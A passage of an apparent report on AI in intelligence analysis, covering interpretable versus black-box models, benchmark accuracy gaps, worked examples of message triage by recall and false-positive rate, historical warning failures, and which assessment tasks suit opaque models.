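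A structured comparison of hypotheses needs no past cases. The best-known version is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation, such as an attack, a real exercise, or a bluff to win concessions, and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each piece fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. If the Joint Intelligence Committee had filled in such a table in 2002, somebody might have added a column for the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But the analyst can only compare evidence that someone has already found, and her marks are still personal judgements.

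Any of these methods can become too complex to follow. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) gives the example of a linear model, which has a simple form but is hard to understand in practice when it has many variables. A warning score with four hundred indicators has the same problem. Analysts can reasonably test whether a method is explainable by checking that a colleague could work through one case by hand and say where she disagrees.

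### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the common assumption that simple methods, though easier to check, must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people who use black boxes in criminal justice and healthcare should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would itself be a model and could replace the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. In the version published in 2019, she calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

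*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they don't find out whether they needed the black box. For high-stakes decisions, where one missed case may be too many, it advises always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

Rudin denied that a trade-off between accuracy and explainability must exist, but researchers still disagree about how often one does. According to *Improving Explanations* (2026), one side holds that simpler models lose accuracy because they are simple, while the other holds that the loss seldom appears in practice. Researchers can measure any loss by running simpler and more complex models on the same data.

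### Accuracy on tables of data

In a study of 90 datasets, the best black-box model beat the best transparent model on 62 of them, or 68.89 per cent. INSEAD Knowledge's widely read article about the study, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, says instead that a transparent model was no less accurate on almost 70 per cent of the datasets. The article's writers carried out the study with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp.

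More encouragingly, Goethals and her colleagues found that black boxes performed only slightly better than transparent models on most datasets. The black box did much better on a few, and the transparent model did on a few others. The transparent models were limited to seven rules, tree nodes or weights, and the black boxes included neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees). The gap tended to be larger where no simple dividing line separated the classes, and smaller where the data contained a lot of irrelevant information. Training small transparent models to copy the best black box's predictions made them slightly more accurate on average than training them on the original data. The researchers recommend starting with a transparent model and moving to an opaque one only if the gain matters.

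Transparent models have also become better than a short list of rules. In a generalised additive model, each variable has its own curve instead of a single weight, and the prediction comes from adding up the heights of the curves:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here g(y) is the prediction on a suitable scale and each f is a curve the analyst can inspect. The curve for rail traffic, for example, might stay flat up to twenty trains a night and then climb steeply. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

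Black-box models have improved too. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables, using 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten now consists entirely of pretrained table models and systems that automatically tune and combine many models. A pretrained table model learns from a huge number of other tables, mostly artificial, and then makes predictions on a new table without further training, in a way its user cannot follow.

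TabArena measures how far a method falls short with a figure called improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as

(method's error − best method's error) / method's error × 100%

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes transparent models in its October 2026 results. When the task was to predict a number, the best method's error was on average about 16 per cent lower than that of the explainable boosting machine, a leading additive model, and 39 per cent lower than that of a linear model. These gaps overstate the advantage of any one black box, because the "best method" is whichever did best on each dataset, which nobody knows in advance.

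A 16 per cent gap in error is often harmless. If the additive model's forecasts of nightly rail traffic are typically wrong by 50 trains, the best method's would be wrong by 42. An analyst who sees 600 trains where she expected 100 would reach the same judgement with either. But an analyst who rejects a black box in favour of the linear model, the crudest alternative, may give up more accuracy than she needs to.

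Even among transparent models, the more readable ones can be less accurate. On a bicycle-rental dataset in *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the explainable boosting machine's error fell from 99.8 to 49.4 when it could use pairs of variables as well as single ones. But Koike argues that the resulting charts are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what she knows about the subject. Koike's own model uses fifteen components, each shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. Its error was 66.0, a third higher than the boosting machine's error with pairs.

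An analyst also can't choose a transparent method by reputation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen combinations of transparent method and task on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. The methods had no stable ranking when sorting cases into two classes. Telling an attack from an exercise is a two-class task, so the analyst would have to try several methods on her own data.

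These benchmarks differ from intelligence work in two ways. TabArena excludes tables with fewer than 500 training rows, and strategic warning rarely has 500 past cases. TabArena also shuffles each table before splitting it, so the test rows resemble the training rows, whereas an analyst usually has to predict for a later year or a different country. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) found that freely available pretrained models lost to carefully tuned traditional methods when the new rows came from a group absent from the training data. Prior Labs says its newer model has closed most of that gap. The *Beyond IID* result means that a black box's lead on a leaderboard may not hold when the model is applied to a different army, but it doesn't show that transparent models are better, because the traditional methods that won were often opaque too.

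### Images, speech and free text

All these comparisons depend on tables whose columns mean something, such as the number of trains or the days of leave cancelled. Much of what reaches an intelligence agency isn't like that. A satellite photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 points is a million brightness values, and none of them means anything alone. If a tank moves a few metres, thousands of them change. An additive model with a curve for each point could not recognise the tank, because recognising it depends on the pattern that many points make together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on many variables interacting, though they remain competitive on tables, especially small ones.

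Speech and free text pose the same problem. The word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and "the wedding is on Friday" may refer to a wedding or a bomb, depending on who is talking and what they said earlier. Keyword search still works well when the wording is predictable. For example, it can find every report that mentions a ship's registration number, and using a language model instead would only add cost and doubt. Keyword search fails when people can say the same thing in many ways or are trying to hide what they mean.

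Recent work shows how including text or pictures in a table introduces opacity. Prior Labs tested its models on 40 such tables, half with a picture column and half with free text. The models beat all previously published methods, with a wider lead on text. For the pictures, a separate neural network first turned each image into a string of numbers, which the standard procedure then compressed to thirty. Those thirty numbers have no names. An analyst could fit a regression to them and print all thirty weights, but she still wouldn't know what in the photograph each number represented.

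### What finance professionals put first

Banks face a similar choice, and regulators check the result. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked twenty finance professionals in interviews to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before anyone discusses the rest. Ease of understanding then decided whether people would use the system, and cost and speed limited what was practical. They did not describe the choice as a single trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

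One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that a bank wouldn't get approval for a system without explainability. Two project managers at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow black boxes in decision-making. In Asia, where the rules were looser, a developer used an opaque model with unconventional data to expand a bank's credit-card base by 40 per cent. When the same developer showed SHAP charts to business colleagues, they couldn't understand them because they were used to regression weights. The developer had to translate the charts into plain categories by hand.

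This sample is small, mostly European, and based on what people say they do, but the order of the questions is still useful to an analyst. She should first ask whether a method, explainable or not, is accurate enough for this kind of question. A search that misses 780 relevant reports fails that test, however well she documents it. Then she can ask whether the assessment would meet the written standards and whether its readers could follow the reasoning. She should rank time higher than the bankers did, because a method that takes three weeks is useless for an assessment due tomorrow.

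Accuracy is also much harder to establish in intelligence than in banking. Banks see whether thousands of loans are repaid, and one interviewee described checking a model's errors every quarter. He called accuracy a "solved problem" because the models that regulators allow are so stable. An intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right, or never find out. European supervisors rule out opaque models for banks, but neither PHIA's standards nor Directive 203 prohibits analysts from using them.

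### Opaque extraction, transparent reasoning

An analyst can use a mixed design, in which an opaque model extracts facts from material that simple methods can't handle and a transparent method combines them. Evite and colleagues mention that banks already use language models to pull events out of news and company disclosures and feed them into risk models.

For the army exercise, the analyst might write a dozen factual questions, such as whether a field hospital has received blood. The model reads all forty thousand reports and fills in a table, giving for each answer the date, the place, the sentence it relied on and the report's serial number. The analyst then applies her points score or regression to the table, or uses it as the evidence for comparing hypotheses.

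She can follow every step after the model has filled in the table, so she can see which answers most need checking. In the regression above, changing the answer on blood from "yes" to "no" lowers the chance of an attack from 50 per cent back to 20, so she should read the report behind that answer. If changing the answer on leave barely affects the result, she doesn't need to check it. A bare estimate of 80 per cent would give her much less help in deciding what to check.

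With this design, the analyst still has to trust the model's reading. She can catch a false "yes" by opening the reports behind it, but this won't show her what the model missed. A "no" on blood could mean that the hospital has received none, that nobody reported a delivery, or that the model missed the report. A regression treats all three alike unless she gives missing information its own category, and even then she would need to read a sample of the reports from which the model extracted nothing.

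Small error rates also add up. If the model wrongly finds a blood delivery in one report in a thousand, it will find about forty false deliveries in forty thousand reports. A score that adds points if any report mentions blood would then add them for every exercise, including the harmless ones, and the warning would be meaningless even though analysts could follow the arithmetic.

The wording of the questions matters just as much. She can check the answer to "Did the hospital receive blood?" against a sentence in a report, but she cannot do that for "Is the general's tone hostile, from one to ten?" That score hides a judgement by the model, much as "drove evasively" hid a judgement in McMahon's surveillance example. The table will also leave out any army preparations that nobody thought to ask about. She can tell the model to flag reports that seem important but fit none of her questions,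 and read those herself, though she would again be relying on a selection that she cannot inspect.

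## What speed and coverage are worth and what leaving AI out costs

Analysts accept a model's selection of material, even though they cannot inspect how it was made, because the alternative is usually to leave most of the material unread. How much they gain depends mainly on how rare the relevant items are and how often the model flags irrelevant ones. A small increase in the rate of irrelevant flags can eliminate the gain.

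### A million messages

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency has intercepted 1,000,000 messages, and 200 of them matter to an assessment. One person reading a message a minute would need more than nine working years to finish. The agency's analysts have time to read about 5,000.

If the analysts choose 5,000 messages at random, they can expect to find one of the 200 relevant ones. A keyword search that returns about 5,000 messages with a recall of 40 per cent finds 80. A model with a recall of 90 per cent finds 180. If its false-positive rate is 0.5 per cent, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,800 irrelevant messages, so the analysts have about 5,180 to read, only slightly more than they planned. The model's precision is 180 out of 5,180, or about 3.5 per cent.

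The analysts will therefore read about 28 irrelevant messages for each relevant one. Even so, a flagged message is about 170 times more likely to be relevant than one picked at random, because only 0.02 per cent of the original messages were relevant. A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as 99.5 per cent accurate, since it sorts that share of all the messages correctly. But that figure doesn't show that the model is useful, because a program that flagged nothing would be 99.98 per cent accurate.

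The table shows what happens when the numbers change. Recall is 90 per cent throughout, and if the model flags more than 5,000 messages, the analysts read a random sample of 5,000.

| Relevant messages in the million | False-positive rate | Messages flagged | Precision | Relevant messages the analysts find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 1,180 | 15% | 180 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5,180 | 3.5% | 174 |
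| 200 | 1% | 10,180 | 1.8% | 88 |
| 200 | 5% | 50,170 | 0.36% | 18 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 5,020 | 0.36% | 18 |
| 20 | 5% | 50,020 | 0.04% | 2 |

When relevant messages are ten times rarer, the model still finds nine in ten of them, but the analysts read about 280 messages for each one they find. The keyword search would find eight in total, so the model remains better. A higher false-positive rate does more damage, because the model then flags more messages than the analysts can read. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they find 88 relevant messages, barely more than the 80 from the keyword search. The model's advantage disappears at about 1.1 per cent, and at 5 per cent the keyword search finds more than four times as many relevant messages as the model. In a demonstration on 1,000 irrelevant messages, a rise from 0.5 to 1.1 per cent would mean only six more false alarms, eleven instead of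 five. A model that ranks the messages it flags can reduce the problem, since analysts can start at the top, but only if the ranking is good.

Counting messages overstates the value of coverage when the messages repeat one another. Suppose the keyword search has a 40 per cent chance of finding a message that reveals a plan, and the model has a 90 per cent chance. If three messages reveal the same plan and the chances are independent, the search will find at least one 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³) and the model 99.9 per cent of the time. The model therefore helps most when the crucial evidence appears only once. But the chances may not be independent. If all three senders use a code name that nobody thought to search for, the search will miss all three messages.

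### The claim of 45 days a year

Time savings are harder to estimate. An often-repeated figure is that AI could save each analyst 45 days a year. It comes from *The future of intelligence analysis*, by Mitchell, Mariani and colleagues, which the consulting firm Deloitte published in December 2019. The study says that an all-source analyst with AI support could save "as much as 364 hours", or 45.5 working days. In the Turing report, Hughes and colleagues attribute the figure to a US study but give it as "more than 45 days", which presents an upper limit as a minimum.

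The figure of 364 hours is an estimate, not a measurement of analysts' time. Mitchell and colleagues started with the US Department of Labor's description of what intelligence analysts do. Because that description rested on "very few survey responses", they added tasks from similar jobs, such as investigative police officer. They assigned the tasks to stages of the intelligence cycle and roughly estimated how much effort each one takes. Then they applied a formula from Deloitte's earlier research on government work, which uses the amount of social skill, creativity and perception or manual dexterity a task needs to estimate how far AI could automate it. The result is 17.5 per cent of a 2,080-hour working year, which assumes 52 weeks of 40 hours with no holidays.

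The formula starts from tasks that analysts already did, so it leaves out new ones that the study predicts, such as validating the AI's output. It also assumes that the agency has adopted AI at scale. But today's language models can do far more than the tools of 2019, so the true saving could be larger. A single figure doesn't show this uncertainty. Federal News Network's *How automation could free up millions of hours of federal employee time* reports a Deloitte estimate that automation could free between 266 million and 1.1 billion hours a year across the whole US federal workforce, depending on investment. The 45 days are an informed guess about potential, which an analyst can ignore when deciding whether to use a particular model.

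Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that the CIA used to take as long as 24 months to acquire a new technology, and at least nine more to assess its security. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year. Analysts may get their tools sooner as a result, but the speech gives no figure for the time these tools save them. The agency's count of more than 300 AI projects doesn't measure time saved either. To measure it, an agency would have to give the same questions to similar teams, some with the tool and some without, count all their hours, including those spent checking, and compare the quality of their answers.

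Evidence from journalism suggests that automation can save labour. Mitchell and colleagues report that the Associated Press cut its journalists' workload by 20 per cent by automating detailed work such as company earnings stories, and that errors in those stories fell while output rose. But an earnings story follows a template and starts from published figures, so it is much easier to automate than an assessment of a foreign army's intentions.

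### The case that leaving AI out is a risk

SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by an American and an Australian research organisation, found that doubts about what generative AI adds to the work of expert analysts had led some managers to ban it or to allow only narrow uses, such as summarising documents. Their caution is understandable, and the incentives favour it. An approved tool's mistakes may be traced back to the manager who approved it, but nobody will know about the messages a banned tool would have found.

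The Turing report's answer to such managers is based on the standard of comprehensive coverage. In the example, the keyword search misses 120 relevant messages in the agency's own database, which are the kind of information analysts should use under PHIA's standard. If a model could find 100 of them and an analyst declines to run it, her assessment leaves out evidence she could have had. One official whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed warned that being unable to use AI on growing volumes of data could end in "intelligence failure". In the foreword, the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ write that without AI they risk "drowning in data" and missing emerging threats.

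This argument depends on what "available" means. If it covers every message an agency stores, analysts have breached the standard daily for decades. Interviewees told Hughes and colleagues that time pressure already confines them to the sources that seem most relevant, and that they do not fully exploit open sources. If "available" covers only what analysts can reach with methods that work, they have to reach more whenever a better method appears. The second reading is more sensible, and it explains why the Turing report was right to require, in its main text, that someone first show what AI adds. In the example, that would mean measuring the two recall figures, 90 per cent and 40 per cent, on messages like these. Without them, the analyst doesn't know whether she is turning down 100 relevant messages or several thousand useless ones.

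*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) makes a broader case. It was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the American half of the earlier partnership, and the Turing Institute. Strategic warning means alerting leaders to a major threat early enough for them to respond. The report argues that agencies cannot cover the indicators of conflict well without AI, because analysts working by hand are short of time and sometimes leave out relevant data they don't know exists. It argues that agencies that go without AI may lose time to respond to a crisis, and perhaps lives, and may find it harder to understand rivals who use it. It adds that China may be building a warning system of its own.

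Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that no system can yet reliably predict geopolitical crises. They expect the most useful tools to track signs of rising risk and, after a shock, to estimate what might follow. They propose a three-phase programme to develop such tools.

| Phase | Main work | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect missing data on conflicts and agree common standards for it | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
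| 2 | Run many separate models and have analysts compare the results | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3 | Build a single simulation of how conflicts start | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These cost figures are guesses by analogy with the Congressional Budget Office's 2019 estimates for new American military space organisations. Balakrishnan and colleagues used those estimates because they judged that the effort would need staff and management on a similar scale. If the workforce grew to the size of a military department, start-up alone could cost up to $3.24 billion. Training the largest models could cost billions more.

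The team set out to produce a full cost-benefit analysis but concluded that it was impractical for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The report therefore gives rough figures for the costs and none for the benefits. Its evidence that the money would pay off is also thin. It mentions Rhombus Power, a company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks, but it doesn't say how many false alarms either raised. An analyst with a million messages to sort needs only an existing model that works on them, so she can set most of this aside. The report is more useful to the people who decide what her agency should build.

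Ratcliffe told the Amazon audience that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". This approach works well for obvious mistakes. If a new tool crashes or invents a source, somebody notices and the agency can fix it or drop it. But if a model misses 20 relevant messages, or 100, nothing alerts the agency that it should change course. Experimenting with triage is a smart risk only if the agency also funds a way to find out what the tool missed.

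In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for new investment and policy to rebuild the craft of intelligence around software, and warns that otherwise the intelligence community may "find itself obsolete before it knows it". This is a danger to an institution over several years. It gives an agency a reason to use models somewhere, but doesn't give an analyst a reason to use an unsuitable one tonight. An agency that never uses models won't learn where they fail, and will have no basis for choosing one when it needs it.

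### Unread warnings and misread ones

Doing without AI is dangerous if unread material has caused many intelligence failures. Official inquiries provide a rough test of whether it has, because investigators looked at what agencies held before each disaster.

American intelligence agencies have sometimes intercepted warnings but not translated them until after an attack. On 6 December 1941, Japan's consulate in Honolulu sent a message that mentioned the opportunity for a surprise attack. American codebreakers intercepted it but did not translate it until 8 December, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress's joint inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the National Security Agency had intercepted communications shortly beforehand that hinted at imminent terrorist activity, but did not translate them until after the attacks. A model that translates and ranks messages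 within minutes might have shown an analyst both warnings in time, though the 2001 intercepts gave no target or method.

In both cases, however, officials also failed to act on important evidence they had read. In September 1941 Tokyo asked the same consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American officers had a translation by October, but did not treat it as a sign of an attack. The CIA knew in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, held an American visa. According to the 9/11 Commission, nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2001 attacks to a few missed warning signs, only some of which faster reading would have caught.

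Other failures had little to do with unread material. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the warning indicators had reached the people who needed them. Drawing on a congressional committee's draft report, Betts (1978) explains in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that officials disregarded the indicators because they contradicted finished intelligence that played down the chance of war. A Senate committee found that decision-makers did almost the opposite in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, concentrating on the latest raw reports and neglecting more considered analysis. A tool that delivered more raw material faster would not have fixed the first problem and might have made the second worse. Before the invasion of Iraq, analysts had read the reports on weapons but gave them too much weight.

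Unread material contributed to two of the five failures in this small, unsystematic list, but did not fully explain either. AI triage could have helped only with the unread material.

The list may still understate the problem. Investigators start with the warnings that people remember or that turn up in the files, so they are unlikely to find a message that nobody opened among millions of others. The volume of material has also grown enormously since most of these cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite a director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, as saying that on current trends agencies could soon need more than eight million imagery analysts. That is over five times the number of people in the whole government who held top-secret clearances. But hindsight also pushes the list towards overstating the problem. An investigator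 who knows what happened finds the one message that mattered far more obvious than an analyst would have when reading it among 28 irrelevant ones.

### Betts, Heuer and the value of more information

Betts, an American political scientist, argued from cases like these that major failures in warning are caused mainly by the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and less by analysts' failure to detect relevant data. He thought reorganisation could not solve the problem, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay over time. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States had already tried an equivalent of each and had still failed to foresee the war.

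The 1973 case also shows that false alarms can do more than waste analysts' time. In May, Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. An analyst can discard a message that a model wrongly flagged within a minute, but a false warning that reaches the cabinet may lead ministers to discount the next one.

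Suppose that one message reveals an attack, that an analyst who reads it interprets it correctly half the time, and that leaders act on half of the correct warnings. The chance that the government acts is 10 per cent with the keyword search (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 22.5 per cent with the model (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). Even perfect triage could raise it only to 25 per cent, so three-quarters of such attacks would still succeed, much as Betts would expect. Betts gives good reasons to doubt that AI could end intelligence failures, but they don't justify leaving the messages unread when the model more than doubles the chance of preventing an attack.

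Betts also wrote mainly about surprise attacks by states, which involve large forces and produce many signs. A terrorist plot may leave only a few traces among millions of messages, so finding them is probably a bigger part of the problem than it is with an attack by a state. Betts recalls that even in the 1970s, as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, he "never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to my work".

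Richards Heuer raised a different doubt in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, where he described an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with eight expert horse-race predictors. Each chose the facts he found most useful from a list of 88. They then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using five facts about each horse, then 10, 20 and 40. On average their predictions did not become more accurate, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy with five facts, so the extra information made them overconfident.

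AI could produce the same effect on a larger scale. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use additional data to confirm what they already believe, and suggest that AI could give financial analysts about 30 times their current data. They attribute that number to early experience, although they derive it in a footnote from forecasts of data growth. The danger exists even if the figure is wrong. An analyst who reads 180 messages that point to an attack may feel much surer than one who reads 80, even if the extra 100 only repeat information from the first 80.

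Slovic's experts, though, began with the five facts they considered most useful, so by their own account everything they received afterwards was less important. An analyst who reads 5,000 random messages and finds one relevant one doesn't start with the most useful facts. The experiment suggests that more information soon stops helping once someone has the essentials, but it doesn't show that she can do without them. A model is more useful if it finds the one message that contradicts everyone's view than if it finds a hundred that support it. If the analyst can choose, she should ask for messages that would count against her current judgement.

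Finding material is also only part of an analyst's job. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that the core of analysts' work is "sensemaking", which includes forming hypotheses and deciding between competing interpretations. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* says that agencies today are limited by how much they can prioritise, interpret and act on in time, rather than by how much they can collect. Triage directly helps agencies prioritise. It helps them interpret material and act on it in time only if analysts spend the time they save on thinking and their managers don't simply ask for more reports.

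Other uses of AI might help when people have read the evidence and misjudged it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a system could keep testing an assessment's assumptions and alert senior managers when new evidence no longer fits it. This would have addressed the actual fault in October 1973, but the officials who dismissed the warning indicators could have dismissed the alert too. Mitchell and colleagues report no test of whether people heed such alerts.

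### The same haystack again

The model's recall of 90 per cent is an average, and recall may be much lower for messages from a new group. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model may keep looking in the same places. People usually build such a model from messages that earlier analysts marked as relevant, so it learns what those messages had in common, and the messages of a new group with different habits may have little in common with them.

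Suppose that 160 of the 200 relevant messages come from familiar groups and 40 from a new one. The model finds 95 per cent of the messages from the familiar groups (152) but only 10 per cent of those from the new group (four), so its true recall is 78 per cent. A test on last year's messages would have shown 95 per cent, because the new group wasn't in them. The model still finds almost twice as many relevant messages as the keyword search, but it misses 36 of the 40 from the group the agency knows least about.

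The gap can also persist through retraining. The analysts read only the messages the model flags and mark the relevant ones, and the developers use those marks to retrain it. Nobody marks the 36 missed messages, so the next version is no better at finding them. Warning models can have the same problem. One academic told Balakrishnan and colleagues that current systems tend to "fight the last war".

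Keyword searches have this weakness too, since people choose search terms from what they already know. But an analyst can read a list of terms and notice that nothing on it relates to the new group. She can't do that with the model, so she needs to keep some of her reading time for material it did not choose. Reading at random won't achieve much, because if she reads 500 of the messages the model ignored, she has about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the 44 it missed. She will do better to read a new channel, an unfamiliar language or a source that the model has rarely handled.

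### Checking and the time it uses up

How much of the time saved by a model goes on checking its output depends on the task. Suppose a report takes ten minutes to read and an AI summary of it takes one. An analyst who checks every summary against the full report spends eleven minutes, one more than if she had read only the report. If she checks one in five, she spends three minutes on average and saves seven, but she misses any errors in the other four summaries. With the sorting model, she rarely has to choose between saving time and checking the output, because she reads every flagged message anyway and can see whether the model was right to flag it.

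The time saved is small even if Deloitte's estimate is correct. It amounts to 364 hours over 260 working days, or 84 minutes a day. An analyst who spends that long writing prompts, opening citations and correcting drafts saves no time overall.

Mitchell and colleagues take the danger seriously, and point to what happened when hospitals introduced electronic health records. Nurses and clerical staff saved a good deal of time on paperwork, but doctors took longer to document visits because the new system had shifted some of the clerical work to them. Something similar could happen in intelligence. An agency that intercepts messages may save thousands of hours by having a model summarise them, while the all-source analysts who receive the summaries spend extra hours checking them. If the agency measures only its own hours, it may report a saving even though the government as a whole has lost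 time.

People can also waste a model's work by ignoring it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a US federal agency that tried out an AI system to generate leads for its investigators. The investigators also produced their own leads and could not follow up all of them. They started with their own and rarely got to the system's.

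## Which assessment tasks suit an opaque model

Before giving a task to an opaque model, an analyst should ask how easily she can check the output against something outside the model, and how much of her assessment will rest on that output. A translation is easy to check because a linguist can play the recording. To check an estimate that an attack is 80 per cent likely, she would have to redo the assessment by hand or wait to see whether the army attacks. The model's own explanation doesn't count as a check, because it is another output of the same model.

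A rough formula combines the two questions. Let e be the share of outputs with a serious error, d the share of those errors that a check would catch, H the harm an uncaught error does, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

e × d × H > c

Suppose a model seriously mistranslates one intercept in fifty, a linguist catches nine in ten of these errors, and an uncaught error wastes 20 hours of analysts' time. Checking an intercept then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 20 hours, or about 22 minutes, so a ten-minute check is worth doing. If an error would waste only two hours, the check saves about two minutes and the linguist should skip it. With a forecast of war, an analyst has almost no chance of catching an error before the event, so checking barely helps. She can only reduce the harm an error would do, by relying less on the forecast.

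| Task | What goes in and comes out | Cheapest outside check | What usually rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and transcription | Foreign text or speech in, readable text out | A linguist compares a passage with the original | Little in sorting, a lot in a quoted passage |
| Object detection | Images in, labelled objects and counts out | A person looks at the image | A single fact, sometimes a warning |
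| Sorting and summarising | Many reports in, a short list or digest out | She opens the reports, though not the ones left out | What she reads next |
| Finding patterns | Records in, links or anomalies out | She tests the pattern on new records | A lead, or a decision about a person |
| Proposing hypotheses | A question and evidence in, possible explanations out | She compares each one with the evidence | Almost nothing at first |
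| Explaining causes and intentions | Evidence in, an account of why out | Later evidence, often years away | The main judgement |
| Forecasting | A question and evidence in, a probability out | The event itself | The main judgement |
| Drafting judgements | Notes and reports in, finished prose out | She traces each sentence to a source | The whole assessment |

The last column describes typical uses, which the analyst can often change. Little depends on a machine translation if it only determines which messages a linguist reads first, but a great deal does if ministers act on one sentence of it.

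### Translation and satellite images

A translation can be fluent even when the model has dropped a negative, mistranslated slang or got a name wrong because the line was noisy, so an analyst who doesn't know the language has no reason to suspect an error. An agency needs error rates for the dialects and types of recording it handles, because a model that translates newspapers well may do badly on soldiers talking over a radio. The agency can reasonably use the model to translate everything, as long as a linguist checks each passage the assessment relies on.

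Object detection also suits an opaque model because people can check its results quickly. If a model marks a tank in a satellite image, a trained person can confirm or reject it within seconds by looking at the same image. Decoys, camouflage and bad weather cause errors. Tanks that the model misses are much harder to find, because somebody has to search the images it didn't mark.

A model's counts can be useful even if they are wrong, as long as its error rate stays constant. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of the vehicles at a base. If the true number rises from 100 to 600, the model's count rises from 90 to 540, and the increase is obvious. But if the number of vehicles doubles from 100 to 200 while snow halves the share the model finds to 45 per cent, the model would count 90 both times and the analyst would see no change.

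The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) already sends out products of this kind without a person handling them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that in June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described a standard label for them, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label indicates whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth said that these products circulate at the highest levels of government, and that commanders and the president need to know what they are looking at so they can ask questions. Circulation at that level shows that the agency is confident in the models, but the article's account of his speech includes no error rates.

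Whitworth also suggested that a person may need to double-check the model's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He sensibly chose these because the stakes are high, but some are much easier to check than others. A person can confirm from an image that a tank is there. Warning also requires judging why it is there, which the image may not show.

### Sorting and summarising reports

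A sorting model selects a short list from a pile of reports. The message-sorting example showed how much this can help when relevant items are rare, and how hard it is to check what the list leaves out.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar task. The models had to predict the outcomes of real past events by searching a store of dated news articles, and to cite their sources. They could not see any article published after a chosen date. A separate AI system then assembled a reference set of the evidence that had turned out to matter. On average, about 63 per cent of the sources that the models cited were in that set. Some of the other 37 per cent may also have been useful, since the set was not exhaustive. An analyst could tolerate that rate in a reading list, where irrelevant sources would only waste some of her time, but it would be much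 worse in a summary that she doesn't intend to check.

Summaries usually go wrong by leaving something out. For example, a model can shorten "A source with indirect access claims that leave has been cancelled" to "leave has been cancelled", which omits the reason for doubt. The CIA's OSIRIS platform already uses models to summarise large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

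Lost caveats are more dangerous when a source is deliberately lying. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that dishonest agents can use language models to invent intelligence. In Mulligan's example, an agent gives a model the names of colleagues, the structure of the organisation and his own past reporting, and gets back plausible stories to sell. A model summarising such a report may repeat the story but omit the handling officer's doubts about the agent. The analyst can check that the summary matches the report, but this won't show whether the report is true.

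### Patterns and hypotheses

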